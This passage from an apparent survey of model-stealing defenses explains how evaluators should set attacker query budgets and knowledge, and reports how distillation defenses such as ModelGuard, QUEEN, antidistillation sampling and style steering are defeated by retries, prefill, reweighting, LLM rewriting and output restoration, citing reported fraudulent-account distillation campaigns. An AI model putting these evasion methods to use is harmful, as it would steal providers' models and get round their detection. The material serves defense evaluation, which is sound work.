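The retries became useful when the budget grew. Libon and colleagues tried 1, 1.5, 2, 3 and 4 calls per prompt, retrying each prompt at most twice. At the three weakest defense settings, two calls per prompt almost restored the accuracy of a substitute trained without the defense, so the query multiplier was about 2 and the attacker needed no new prompts. Retrying made almost no difference with the defense off, so the undefended substitute is a fair reference even though its attacker made only one call per prompt. At the strongest setting, well outside the range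 in the table, extra calls made no difference because the victim rarely produced a usable answer.

These retries work only if the attacker can recognize a wrong answer. That is easy with GSM8K, which comes with solutions. An attacker using problems that lack reference solutions would need another check, such as asking several times and taking the most common answer, and the multiplier would probably be higher.

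The prefill result is the clearest evidence that the interface matters. Making every answer begin with the word "First" raised the substitute's accuracy by about five percentage points at every budget. Libon and colleagues found that the victim was more certain of its next tokens after this opening, so the defense changed the victim's top choice less often, as in the example with a 98% token. The attacker needs no extra calls, but the service must allow prefill.

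Libon and colleagues count only prompts and calls toward the attacker's budget. They leave out computing on the attacker's own machines, which includes cleaning the text, reweighting the collected answers and training the substitute, because the provider can't control it. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, show how much this assumption can matter. After distillation, they trained the substitute further by having it attempt problems and rewarding correct answers. They tested antidistillation sampling at strengths that cut the victim's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. At the two lower strengths, the defense clearly harmed the substitute at first, but the gap almost disappeared after the extra training. The defended answers still helped the attacker, since the substitute ended up better than one that had the extra training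 but no distillation.

The attacker in that experiment made no additional calls, so the query multiplier, measured after the extra training, was close to 1 at the two lower strengths. The substitute had only half a billion parameters, and this kind of training takes a lot of compute for large models, so the training is "free" only in the sense that the provider can't limit it. To compare attackers fairly, an evaluator should report how much compute each one used.

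### Giving the attacker an honest user's retries

If the result depends so heavily on the budget, the evaluator needs a reason for choosing one. Libon and colleagues propose basing it on how much the defense harms customers. A customer who gets a wrong answer will ask again. The attacker uses the same service and gets the same wrong answers, so the evaluator should allow the attacker as many tries per prompt as a customer would need to get a right one. They call this the matched-utility budget.

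If the victim answers prompt $i$ correctly with probability $a_i$, and each try is independent, a user needs $1/a_i$ tries on average. The budget is the sum over all prompts:

$$Q = \sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{1}{a_i}$$

This is usually more than the victim's overall accuracy suggests. If the victim were right 70% of the time on each of the 5,231 prompts, the user would need an average of 1.43 tries per prompt, for a budget of about 7,500 calls. If it were right 95% of the time on half the prompts and 45% on the other half, its overall accuracy would still be 70%, but the average would rise to 1.64 tries and the budget to about 8,600 calls. The hardest prompts contribute the most to the total, which becomes infinite if there is even one prompt the victim never solves.

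Libon and colleagues therefore counted only the prompts that the victim solved within 16 tries, which were more than 90% of all prompts at the five settings in their main analysis. This makes their estimate too low. They also interpolated between the budgets they had tested instead of training substitutes at exactly this budget. With those approximations, the attacker recovered almost all of the lost accuracy at the stronger settings, where customers would need the most retries.

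One advantage of the proposal is that the attacker's budget grows with the strength of the defense. An owner can't make the defense look better just by making the answers worse, because the attacker then gets more queries.

But the argument assumes that customers retry until they get the right answer, and many can't tell when an answer is wrong. Someone who already knew the solution to a math problem, for example, would often have no reason to ask. Customers who can't spot a wrong answer would accept it and make fewer calls than the formula predicts, while an attacker with an answer key could use every retry. The defense still harms these customers, but an evaluator can't express that harm as a number of calls to allow the attacker.

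The argument also justifies a number of tries per prompt, not a total number of calls. A provider could let a customer ask 20 questions an average of one and a half times each without letting anyone make 8,000 calls. Whether an attacker can make that many depends on account limits and detection, which the customer's retries don't determine. However, if the defense makes retrying normal, repeated prompts become a weaker sign of an attack.

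*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that an evaluation of such a defense must also assess how fluent and usable the victim's reasoning is. A customer who received the "fiber" answer might well retry because of its reasoning, even though the final number was right. Counting those retries would make the matched-utility budget larger.

This budget probably works best as a minimum. A defense that fails against an attacker limited to an honest user's retries offers little protection against one who will pay for more queries. For the upper end, Libon and colleagues suggest comparing what the attacker could afford with the cost of the next-best alternative, such as training a similar model from scratch. Training a leading language model is extremely expensive, so a very large query budget could still be worthwhile for the attacker.

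### Budgets in observed campaigns

Reports of real distillation campaigns describe far larger query budgets than the experiments used. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax. Libon and colleagues tested budgets of up to 20,924 calls. The smallest of the three campaigns was about seven times that size, and the largest was more than 600 times that size.

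The average is fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a per-account limit would have to be very low to stop such a campaign and would probably block many customers too. Anthropic also describes a single proxy network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated traffic. An evaluator should therefore set the budget for the attacker as a whole, not for each account. *AI Model Extraction Attacks* (Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) reports that detectors that judge each client separately, such as PRADA, failed when the attacker was no longer assumed to use only one client.

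In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese AI companies of distillation, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three Anthropic had named. The advisory puts the total at billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The targeted models include versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies describe attackers who send requests through official APIs, cloud providers and resellers, and switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one.

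According to the advisory, the companies save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. If a subscription charges a flat fee, extra calls within its limits cost nothing, so converting a query multiplier at API prices would overstate the attacker's expense. The companies also reportedly check the quality of the answers to detect countermeasures, so an attacker who trains on obvious nonsense seems unrealistic. The agencies recommend subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers, which would leave most customers unaffected as long as false alarms are rare.

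These figures come from a company with a commercial interest and from government agencies, and outsiders can't check them. Javaheri and colleagues note that similar allegations against DeepSeek in 2025 drew a rebuttal before they resurfaced. The totals also differ from $Q$ in an experiment, because not every exchange produced an answer for a substitute to imitate. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek used Claude to grade other answers, and the agencies report that MiniMax used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to develop its own software. A test that trains a substitute only on the victim's worked solutions doesn't measure whether a defense would interfere with either use.

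Budgets of millions of queries are not realistic for every service. Oliynyk and colleagues cite a survey of deployed AI systems in which outsiders usually couldn't query the model at all. Unlimited queries were the second most common answer, and some systems allowed fewer than 100 or fewer than 1,000. A budget of 1,000 queries may be high for a classifier inside a company's product, while 20,000 is tiny for a public language model. Few evaluators could repeat a campaign of 13 million exchanges, but they can extend the learning curve far enough to see whether it levels off. If the defended substitute is still improving at the largest budget tested, the evaluator has measured how much the defense slows the attack at that budget, but has no evidence that it caps the substitute's performance.

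## Deciding what the attacker knows about the defense

In *QUEEN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested their defense on a model that sorts small photographs into ten classes. When the attacker trained a substitute model on the released probabilities, it was 10% accurate, no better than guessing. When the attacker ignored the probabilities and kept only the top class of each answer, accuracy rose to 81%. This change required no extra queries or images, and the attacker only had to suspect that something was wrong with the probabilities.

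### Four levels of knowledge

The entry K in a defense claim, the attacker's knowledge of the defense, can take roughly four values.

| What the attacker knows | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Train on the released outputs as they come |
| That the outputs may be altered | Keep only the top class, clean up or rewrite text, give more weight to useful answers |
| The method | Run the defense on other models to learn how to undo it |
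| Everything except secret keys | The same, with the owner's exact settings |

Security researchers usually assume the last of these. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a nineteenth-century cryptographer, held that a cipher should stay safe even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An owner can replace a leaked key in minutes but may need months of research to replace a leaked method. Methods also leak easily, since employees change jobs and attackers can study the outputs. Researchers who invent a model stealing defense normally publish it, often with the code.

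Real attackers may know much less. A provider doesn't have to say which defense it runs, and it can choose to alter answers only for accounts it suspects. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) proposes a defense that relies on this. A flagged account keeps receiving plausible answers, so the attacker keeps paying for data that turns out to be poor for training a model.

An attacker who doesn't know about the defense probably won't stay unaware for long. The attacker will test the substitute at some point, and a score far below expectations suggests a defense. The attacker can then process the answers already collected differently, without sending another query. An evaluator who assumes an unaware attacker should therefore explain why the attacker would never test the substitute.

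An attacker can also adapt without knowing which defense is in use. The techniques in the second row of the table work for an attacker who only suspects there is a defense, so an owner must test against them even if the method is sure to stay secret.

### Estimating the clean output

Many classifier defenses apply a fixed rule to the clean probabilities before releasing them. An attacker who knows the rule can try to reverse it before training the substitute. Suppose the victim gives an image 70% for cat, 25% for dog and 5% for truck, and the defense always swaps the second and third probabilities. The attacker sees 70%, 5% and 25%, and recovers the clean probabilities by swapping the last two back. If the defense instead releases 70%, 15% and 15% for every image with a similar clean output, the attacker can only guess which of those clean outputs was the original.

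An attack called D-DAE learns the reversal from examples:

1. The attacker trains several small models on public data. These are called shadow models.
2. The attacker runs images through the shadow models and applies the defense to their outputs. This gives pairs of clean and altered outputs.
3. The attacker trains another network, the restorer, to predict the clean output from the altered one.
4. The attacker passes the victim's released outputs through the restorer and trains the substitute on the results.

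The original version of D-DAE trains a classifier to recognize which defense is running, so an attacker who only suspects that there is a defense may be able to identify it.

Tang and colleagues proposed a more direct method. The attacker lists possible clean outputs, applies the defense to each, keeps the clean outputs whose defended versions are close to the released output, and averages them. If the list covers all the possibilities in the right proportions, this average has the smallest expected squared error of any estimate. A complete list would be too long, so they tested a version called partial Bayes, or pBayes, which uses a sample of a million candidates.

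Tang and colleagues drew these candidates from near the victim's true clean outputs for the attacker's own queries. They point out that the attacker isn't told which clean output belongs to which image, and that they scattered the candidates fairly widely. Even so, pBayes was tested with information that a real attacker couldn't get.

### ModelGuard

Tang and colleagues developed ModelGuard to defend against an attacker who knows the victim's architecture, has images from a similar domain, can send unlimited queries and can reproduce the defense exactly. For some defenses, this assumes the attacker knows more than "everything except secret keys". Reproducing Adaptive Misinformation, for example, requires the owner's misinformation model, which the owner can keep private even if the method is public.

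ModelGuard can change the probabilities in an answer but not the top class, and the absolute changes can total at most $\varepsilon$. The main experiments use $\varepsilon = 1$, and the largest possible total is 2. Both versions of ModelGuard follow these limits. ModelGuard-W is designed for an attacker who trains on roughly what the service releases, and it selects the probabilities that should mislead that attacker most. ModelGuard-S is designed for an attacker who recovers the clean outputs as well as possible.

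ModelGuard-S is based on a limit from information theory. Let $Y$ be the clean outputs for $N$ queries and $C$ classes, $\hat Y$ the released outputs, and $\tilde Y$ the attacker's estimate of the clean ones. Then for any method of recovery,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde Y - Y\|^2 \;\ge\; \frac{NC}{2\pi e}\exp\!\left(\frac{2}{NC}\,h(Y \mid \hat Y)\right).$$

The conditional entropy $h(Y \mid \hat Y)$ measures how uncertain someone who has seen the released outputs remains about the clean ones. No uncertainty remains in the example with the swapped probabilities, so the limit gives no protection there. ModelGuard-S minimizes the mutual information $I(Y;\hat Y) = h(Y) - h(Y \mid \hat Y)$, the amount that the released outputs reveal about the clean ones, to keep this uncertainty high.

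In practice, the service releases the same output for many different clean outputs. For each class, it keeps a list of representative outputs. If a new clean output is within $\varepsilon$ of one or more representatives, the service releases the first of these on the list. Otherwise, it releases the clean output and adds it to the list.

Choosing the first matching representative instead of the nearest one prevents an attacker from gaining information by repeating a query. The nearest representative can change as the list grows, so a repeated query might get a different answer. Tang and colleagues tried the nearest-match rule on a classifier for 256 kinds of object. When they repeated 50,000 queries, 2,335 answers changed, and averaging the two answers reduced the attacker's error on those queries from 0.300 to 0.193.

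The table shows the paper's main results for this classifier, which was 85.67% accurate. The attacker sent 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Reverse Sigmoid and Prediction Poisoning are earlier defenses that distort the probabilities to disrupt training. For fidelity, the paper reports only the highest value from any attack.

| Defense | Copy's accuracy, passive attacker | Top class only | pBayes | Best attack: accuracy / fidelity |
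|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.00% | 72.47% | 83.00% | 83.00% / 87.94% |
| Reverse Sigmoid | 76.92% | 72.47% | 82.81% | 82.81% / 87.66% |
| Prediction Poisoning | 66.20% | 72.47% | 82.80% | 82.80% / 87.78% |
| Adaptive Misinformation | 76.22% | 67.20% | 82.78% | 82.78% / 87.89% |
| Rounding to one decimal | 79.53% | 72.47% | 81.76% | 81.76% / 86.16% |
| ModelGuard-W | 56.02% | 72.47% | 80.83% | 80.83% / 85.00% |
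| ModelGuard-S | 71.72% | 72.47% | 75.17% | 75.17% / 79.05% |
| Releasing only the top class | 72.47% | 72.47% | 68.31% | 75.81% / 78.39% |

A test with a passive attacker would rank ModelGuard-W first and Prediction Poisoning second. But against the best attack, Prediction Poisoning is hardly better than no defense, and ModelGuard-W is about five points worse than the two defenses at the bottom of the table. The change was larger on a classifier for 200 bird species, where the copy's accuracy under Prediction Poisoning rose from 49.90% with a passive attacker to 71.16% with pBayes, compared with 71.28% without a defense. Under ModelGuard-W, accuracy rose from 32.14% to 67.69%.

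The help that pBayes received makes some of these results hard to interpret. When the victim's confidence is below the threshold, Adaptive Misinformation releases something close to pure misinformation, which should contain little information about the clean output. Yet pBayes restored nearly all the accuracy, most likely because its candidates came from around the true clean outputs, so any match was already close to the right answer.

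D-DAE had no such help and was much less effective against this defense. The copy's accuracy was 77.38% on the object classifier, about one point better than the passive attack, and 39.09% on the birds, 13 points worse. D-DAE also did worse than the passive attack against ModelGuard-W on both. It worked against Prediction Poisoning, reaching 80.16% on the objects and 60.94% on the birds. The evidence that a real attacker can defeat Prediction Poisoning is therefore fairly strong, but for Adaptive Misinformation and ModelGuard-W it depends on an attack that no real attacker could run as tested. ModelGuard-S held up even against an attacker who had more information than a real one would.

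The 75.17% for ModelGuard-S is still slightly too favorable to the defense. The best attack on the service that releases only the top class reached 75.81%, by sending three randomly cropped or flipped versions of each image and averaging the answers. ModelGuard-S never changes the top class, so an attacker could discard its probabilities and run the same attack. Its worst case is therefore at least 75.81%. The same correction raises the figure from 59.74% to 61.19% on CIFAR-100 and from 85.36% to 86.16% on CIFAR-10.

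In general, a defense that always releases the correct top class can't protect a model better than releasing the top class alone. The advantage of ModelGuard-S over that simpler defense is that it gives customers some information about the probabilities. On CIFAR-10, where the best copy without a defense was 87.86% accurate, neither defense can lower the attacker's accuracy by more than about two points.

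### QUEEN against the same attacks

Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker knows which defense is in use. Their defense, QUEEN, measures how much of each class's typical range a user's queries have covered. Once the coverage passes a threshold, QUEEN returns probabilities meant to push the substitute model's training in the wrong direction.

QUEEN estimates a partly trained copy's output by averaging the outputs of several of its own shadow models. If $\hat y$ is the clean output and $\hat y'$ is this estimate, QUEEN releases valid probabilities as close in direction as possible to $2\hat y' - \hat y$. Suppose the victim gives an image 90% for cat and the copy gives it 60%. Training on the clean output would raise the copy's figure towards 90%, but QUEEN's target is 30%, which lowers it.

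The table shows the accuracy of substitutes trained with 50,000 queries.

| Victim's task | No defense | Passive attacker | Top class only | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.42% | 10.00% | 81.17% | 84.24% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.74% | 1.00% | 53.47% | 58.37% |
| 200 bird species | 80.79% | 0.50% | 69.88% | 70.19% |
| 256 kinds of object | 83.57% | 0.39% | 69.41% | 72.44% |

The passive attacker's copies all did no better than guessing, which an attacker would notice immediately. On CIFAR-10, the defense lowered the passive attacker's accuracy by 77 points but the best attacker's by only three, while the victim's own accuracy fell from 92.74% to 90.01%. The defense did better on birds and objects, where it lowered the best attacker's accuracy by about 11 points and the victim's by two to four.

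Chen and colleagues acknowledge that attacks which restore the outputs weaken QUEEN, and note that these attacks require training shadow models, which takes a lot of compute. But an attacker can keep only the top class of each output without shadow models, and this came within five points of the best attack on all four tasks.

The QUEEN paper compares its defense with ModelGuard-W instead of ModelGuard-S, on the grounds that ModelGuard-W is better in most cases. That is true for passive attackers, but Tang and colleagues, who designed ModelGuard, recommend ModelGuard-S because it resists adaptive ones. The paper therefore shows QUEEN outperforming the version of ModelGuard that its designers advise against.

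### Choosing which answers to learn from

When a language model returns only text, the attacker has no probabilities to restore but can still choose which answers to learn from. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a game in which the owner chooses what to release and the attacker then chooses how much weight to give each answer.

Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the undefended model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $\pi_{\text{rel}}$ be the same for the defended model. The third distribution, $\pi_{\text{eff}}$, is the mix of answers that the attacker effectively trains on after reweighting. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another:

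$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ is zero if $p$ and $q$ are identical, and infinite if $p$ includes an answer that $q$ never gives. The owner must keep the average $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{rel}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ at or below $\varepsilon$, so that customers still get a similar service. The attacker must keep the average $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{eff}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{rel}})$ at or below $\rho$. This lets the attacker emphasize some released answers over others, but not add answers the service would never give. A passive attacker has $\rho = 0$.

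If $v(x,y)$ is the value of an answer for training the substitute, the game is

$$\min_{\pi_{\text{rel}}}\;\max_{\pi_{\text{eff}}}\;\mathbb{E}\,[v(x,y)],$$

where the average is over prompts and over answers drawn from $\pi_{\text{eff}}$.

To find the attacker's best move, hold the released model fixed and charge the attacker a price of $1/\eta$ per unit of divergence. For each prompt, the attacker then maximizes $\mathbb{E}_\pi[v] - \frac{1}{\eta}\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{rel}})$. Consider the distribution

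$$\pi_\eta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{rel}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta v(x,y)}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Putting this into the definition of the divergence and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[v] - \frac{1}{\eta}\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{rel}}) = \frac{1}{\eta}\log Z(x) - \frac{1}{\eta}\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\eta).$$

The attacker's choice of $\pi$ affects only the last term. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best choice is $\pi = \pi_\eta$. The attacker should multiply the weight of each answer by $e^{\eta v}$, with $\eta$ just large enough to use up the budget $\rho$. For example, if two answers are equally likely and have values of 1 and 0, then $\eta = 1.1$ gives the first three times the weight of the second, or 75% to 25%. This uses a budget of about 0.13.

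The same argument with the sign reversed gives the owner's best response, $\pi_{\text{rel}} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{-\lambda v}$, which makes valuable answers less likely. Different definitions of value lead to different defenses. One definition is how far a training step on the answer would reduce the substitute's loss on the task:

$$v_{\text{grad}} = -\langle \nabla L,\; \nabla \log \pi_{\text{stu}}(y \mid x)\rangle$$

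Here $\pi_{\text{stu}}$ is the substitute, or the owner's proxy for it. Using this value in the owner's formula gives the principle behind antidistillation sampling.

Allouah and colleagues also propose a cheaper measure, $\log \pi_{\text{ref}} - \log \pi_{\text{stu}}$, which is high for answers that the victim finds much more likely than the proxy does. The owner's formula then becomes

$$\pi_{\text{rel}} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1-\gamma}\;\pi_{\text{stu}}^{\,\gamma},$$

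with $\gamma$ in place of $\lambda$. They call this defense Product-of-Experts because it multiplies the probabilities from the two models. In practice, they apply it to one token at a time.

Both defenses come from a formula that minimizes the average value of the released answers, which is what matters against a passive attacker. Allouah and colleagues prove that the full game also has an optimal defense that anticipates the reweighting, but neither defense they tested is the optimal one. We should therefore expect both to have some weakness against an adaptive attacker.

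### What reweighting recovers

The adaptive attacker in the experiments collects the same answers as the passive one. During training, it compares the update each answer in a small batch would produce with the update that would reduce the loss on a separate set of problems, and gives answers exponentially more weight the more closely the two match. An answer that consists mostly of the word "raiding" gets very little weight. The attacker needs the separate set of problems, but no further queries and no knowledge of the defense.

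The three models were the same as in the original test of antidistillation sampling. The problems in MATH are harder than those in GSM8K.

| Task and defense | Victim's accuracy | Passive copy | Adaptive copy | Time to generate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87.2% | 57% | 56.7% | 1× |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82.1% | 34% | 51.5% | 2.9× |
| GSM8K, Product-of-Experts | 81.6% | 39% | 49.5% | 1.6× |
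| MATH, none | 61.8% | 15.2% | 15.3% | 1× |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61.2% | 9.0% | 13.5% | 3.9× |
| MATH, Product-of-Experts | 60.1% | 9.0% | 12.9% | 2.3× |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the passive attacker's score by 23 points but the adaptive attacker's by only five. Product-of-Experts lowered their scores by 18 and seven points, respectively. Reweighting made almost no difference when there was no defense, so it helps by reducing the damage from the defense rather than by improving training in general.

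The ranking changed too. Antidistillation sampling was clearly better against the passive attacker on GSM8K, while Product-of-Experts was two points better against the adaptive one. That two-point difference is about the size of its standard error over three runs, so the two defenses are best treated as tied against the adaptive attacker. Product-of-Experts runs faster, and an automated judge rated its reasoning easier to check.

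The MATH results support the same conclusion, but less strongly. A substitute trained only on problems and their final answers scored 11.25%. One trained on the victim's reasoning, with no defense in place, scored only about four points higher, which leaves little for a defense to prevent.

Allouah and colleagues tested whether a simple filter would work as well as reweighting. They removed answers that contained unexpected scripts or a token repeated more than eight times in a row. Filtering improved the passive copies by only three to five points, and reweighting the unfiltered answers beat it by 13 to 16 points. The filter discarded whole answers, whereas the attacker that Libon and colleagues tested deleted only the repeated text. This difference may explain why cleaning helped so much more in the experiment by Libon and colleagues.

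Adapting still helped the attacker when the owner's proxy was changed from 3 billion parameters to 1.5 billion. At first, the victim's accuracy under antidistillation sampling fell to 21%. When the strength was reduced to restore the victim's accuracy to about 82%, the passive copy scored 39.8% and the adaptive copy 51.7%.

Allouah and colleagues describe the leakage they measured as a lower bound. Their attacker only reweights answers it already has, and an attacker who can choose prompts, ask again or rewrite the text can also reweight. Using the same three models, Libon and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy with clean-up and retries. Combining these techniques with reweighting would probably recover more than 51.5%.

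### A defense that survives paraphrasing but not rewriting

Ngo and Chattopadhyay's defense leaves the victim's sampling alone and changes its writing style. They use four styles:

- Scratchpad: informal thinking aloud.
- Distractor: a digression about something unrelated before the solution.
- Dead-end: a wrong attempt that the model then corrects.
- Jargon: dense technical language.

To produce a style, the owner records the model's internal activations while it writes in that style and while it writes normally. The owner then adds the average difference to the activations when the model answers a flagged user. A secret key and details of the request, such as the user ID and the time, determine the style, so the attacker can't predict the next style.

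On GSM8K, a mixture of the four styles lowered the accuracy of three substitutes by roughly 9% to 11%. A fourth, stronger substitute lost 6% to 7%. These results are for an attacker who trains on the answers without changing them.

Ngo and Chattopadhyay then tested two ways of cleaning the answers. The first used DIPPER, an older paraphrasing model, to change words and reorder sentences. Substitutes trained on its output remained impaired, so the defense would have looked robust if this had been the only test. The second used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a general language model, with instructions to keep every fact and calculation, cut anything irrelevant and write in a plain, consistent tone. This largely undid the defense, and they list it as a limitation.

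The second attacker didn't know which styles the owner used, but the same instructions work on all four, so the secret key gave no protection. An attacker who knew the styles could write more specific instructions, but Ngo and Chattopadhyay didn't test such an attacker.

The rewriting model is slightly larger than the victim (14 billion parameters versus 12 billion), so some of the recovered accuracy may come from the rewriter's own mathematical ability, even though it is told not to recompute anything. Training a substitute on the rewriter's own solutions would measure this contribution. If that substitute did equally well, the attacker did not need to steal from this victim, and the test would be weak evidence about attacks on a leading commercial model.

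Another attack used the prompt. When the owner produced the jargon style by instructing the model, an attacker could cancel it by demanding plain English. In the example given, the same demand failed when the owner produced the style by changing the model's activations.

The attacker's knowledge of the detector also matters, because the defense acts only on flagged requests. When half or fewer of the training answers came from the altered model, the substitutes did about as well as with no defense. An attacker who learns what triggers the detector therefore needs to get only about half of the queries past it, so K should cover the detector as well as the alteration.

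### How much adaptation is enough

Showing that a defense stops a list of attacks doesn't prove that it will stop the next one. The limit behind ModelGuard-S covers every method of recovering the probabilities, but a copy can be accurate even if the attacker never recovers them. For most defenses, evaluators in practice have to decide which attacks it would be careless to leave out.

Every evaluation should include the countermeasures that take an attacker little effort, because otherwise it mostly measures whether the attacker looked at the data. These include keeping only the top class or averaging predictions over altered versions of an image for a classifier, and cleaning, rewriting and reweighting the answers for a language model.

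At least one attack should also target what the defense depends on. Antidistillation sampling depends on the attacker giving harmful answers as much weight as helpful ones, which an attacker can avoid by reweighting the answers. Ngo and Chattopadhyay's defense depends on the style surviving until training, so a capable rewriter is the natural test, and a paraphraser is a poor substitute.

Each attack also needs to be run without the defense to show that the evaluator has implemented it well, because a weak implementation can make almost any defense look good. In Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the attack that averages over altered images reached only 65.43% without a defense, compared with 87.42% for ordinary training. Tang and colleagues got 87.86% from the same kind of attack.

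The computing power an attack needs also matters, although it rarely rules the attack out. Tang and colleagues' version of D-DAE used 20 shadow models and a million training pairs, and they ran their experiments on a server with a single graphics card. Anyone who can train a substitute of 3 to 8 billion parameters can also rewrite thousands of answers with an open 14-billion-parameter model.

Reporting the result at each level of knowledge shows how much a defense relies on secrecy. On the object classifier, ModelGuard-W held a passive attacker to 56%. An attacker who distrusted the probabilities could have reached about 76% by discarding them and averaging over altered images. One who knew the method reached 81%, but with help that a real attacker wouldn't have. Of the 25-point difference, about 20 points therefore came from the passive attacker not suspecting anything, and about five from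 the method being hidden.

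## Measuring what the defense costs legitimate users

An evaluator can't judge a defense by its protection alone and also needs to measure how much utility legitimate users lose. Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) give the extreme example of a service that answers every query with random noise, which would prevent model stealing but leave a service nobody would pay for. Most defenses have an adjustable strength, so a designer can usually get a larger drop in the substitute model's accuracy by making the service worse.

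### Five measures of cost

| Measure | What it records | Whose losses it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of top-label accuracy | How many more test inputs the service gets wrong | Users who rely on the probabilities |
| L1 distance | The sum of the absolute changes to the class probabilities, from 0 to 2 | Users who care about unlikely classes |
| Information lost, in nats | The KL divergence between clean and released probabilities | Users who act at a fixed confidence threshold |
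| Delay | The extra time per query | Users with a deadline, if the figure is an average |
| False alarms | The share of legitimate accounts or queries that the defense flags | Heavy or unusual users, who may get most of the alarms |

Accuracy is the easiest metric to keep high while making the service worse. Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, point out that an owner can flatten the model's probabilities by raising the temperature, without changing the top class. Accuracy stays the same, but the user learns much less about how sure the model is. Khaled and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle that acts only when the model's confidence passes a threshold. If the threshold is 90% and the defense turns every 95% into 60%, the vehicle no longer acts on those predictions, even though they are as accurate as before.

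The two measures of distance can also disagree. Suppose a model estimates the chance that a patient has a disease. Changing the estimate from 50% to 60% gives an L1 distance of 0.2, and changing it from 10% to 0.1% gives almost the same distance. But a doctor who sees 0.1% would probably rule the disease out. With clean probabilities $p$ and released probabilities $p'$, the KL divergence $\text{KL}(p\,\|\,p')$ is 0.02 nats for the first change and 0.37 nats for the second. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) Putting the released probabilities first would give 0.10 nats for the second change, so an evaluator has to state the order.

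Neither distance shows whether the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Both compare the released output with the clean one, which may be badly calibrated itself. To test calibration, an evaluator can group answers by stated confidence and check what share of each group is right, both with and without the defense.

Measured utility also depends on whose inputs the evaluator uses. *MISLEADER* defines utility as the agreement between the defended and original models on the owner's training data. *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (2026), which protects models that work on networks of linked items, aims for high accuracy on inputs like the private training data. Neither definition covers customers with unusual inputs, although a defense that targets unfamiliar queries will affect them most.

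Khaled and colleagues found that a query to a CIFAR-10 classifier took 0.10 milliseconds without a defense, 4.09 with gradient redirection and 58.02 with Prediction Poisoning. Someone uploading a single photograph wouldn't notice these delays, but video at 30 frames per second leaves about 33 milliseconds for each frame, less than Prediction Poisoning takes. With 100 classes, Prediction Poisoning took 499 milliseconds, because it computes a separate gradient for every class.

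Evaluations of language models also need other measures, such as reasoning quality or customer retries. Allouah and colleagues reported reasoning quality alongside running time for Product-of-Experts, and the matched-utility budget is based on customer retries.

### What three defenses cost

Reverse Sigmoid comes from *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, by Lee, Edwards and colleagues. It aims to keep the top class while distorting the probabilities:

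$$p'_j = a\left(p_j - \beta\left[s\big(\gamma\, s^{-1}(p_j)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right]\right)$$

Here $s$ is the sigmoid function, $\beta$ sets the strength, $\gamma$ sets the shape of the distortion, and $a$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula lowers high probabilities and raises low ones. Two different clean values can give the same released value, so an attacker can't simply invert the formula.

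Lee and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the victim model's architecture, has unlabeled in-distribution inputs, and trains on the released probabilities. The table shows their results at 19,200 queries, with fidelity measured against the clean model.

| Victim's task | Victim's accuracy | Copy's fidelity | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99% → 99% | 93% → 68% | 3.27 nats |
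| Clothing | 87% → 87% | 95% → 70% | 1.72 nats |
| CIFAR-10 | 75% → 73% | 82% → 40% | 1.26 nats |
| CIFAR-100 | 43% → 43% | 48% → 2% | 2.30 nats |
| STL-10 | 51% → 51% | 62% → 37% | 2.20 nats |
| Film reviews | 81% → 81% | 84% → 60% | 0.48 nats |

Lee and colleagues searched for settings that made the copy lose at least 20% of its accuracy, then chose the one that kept the released probabilities most similar to the clean ones. The 20% loss, the paper's headline result, was therefore a target, and the amount of noise needed to reach it is more informative. For digits, 3.27 nats means that the clean and released probabilities differ by a factor of about 26, on a weighted geometric average. A customer who needs the probabilities would get little use from the released ones.

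On CIFAR-10, the victim's accuracy fell by only two points, but the defense changed the model's top class on 15% of the images. *Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen: noise sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one, which offsets some of the damage. These figures imply that between 2% and about 8.5% of all answers changed from right to wrong. Evaluators can catch this by reporting how often the top class changes as well as the accuracy.

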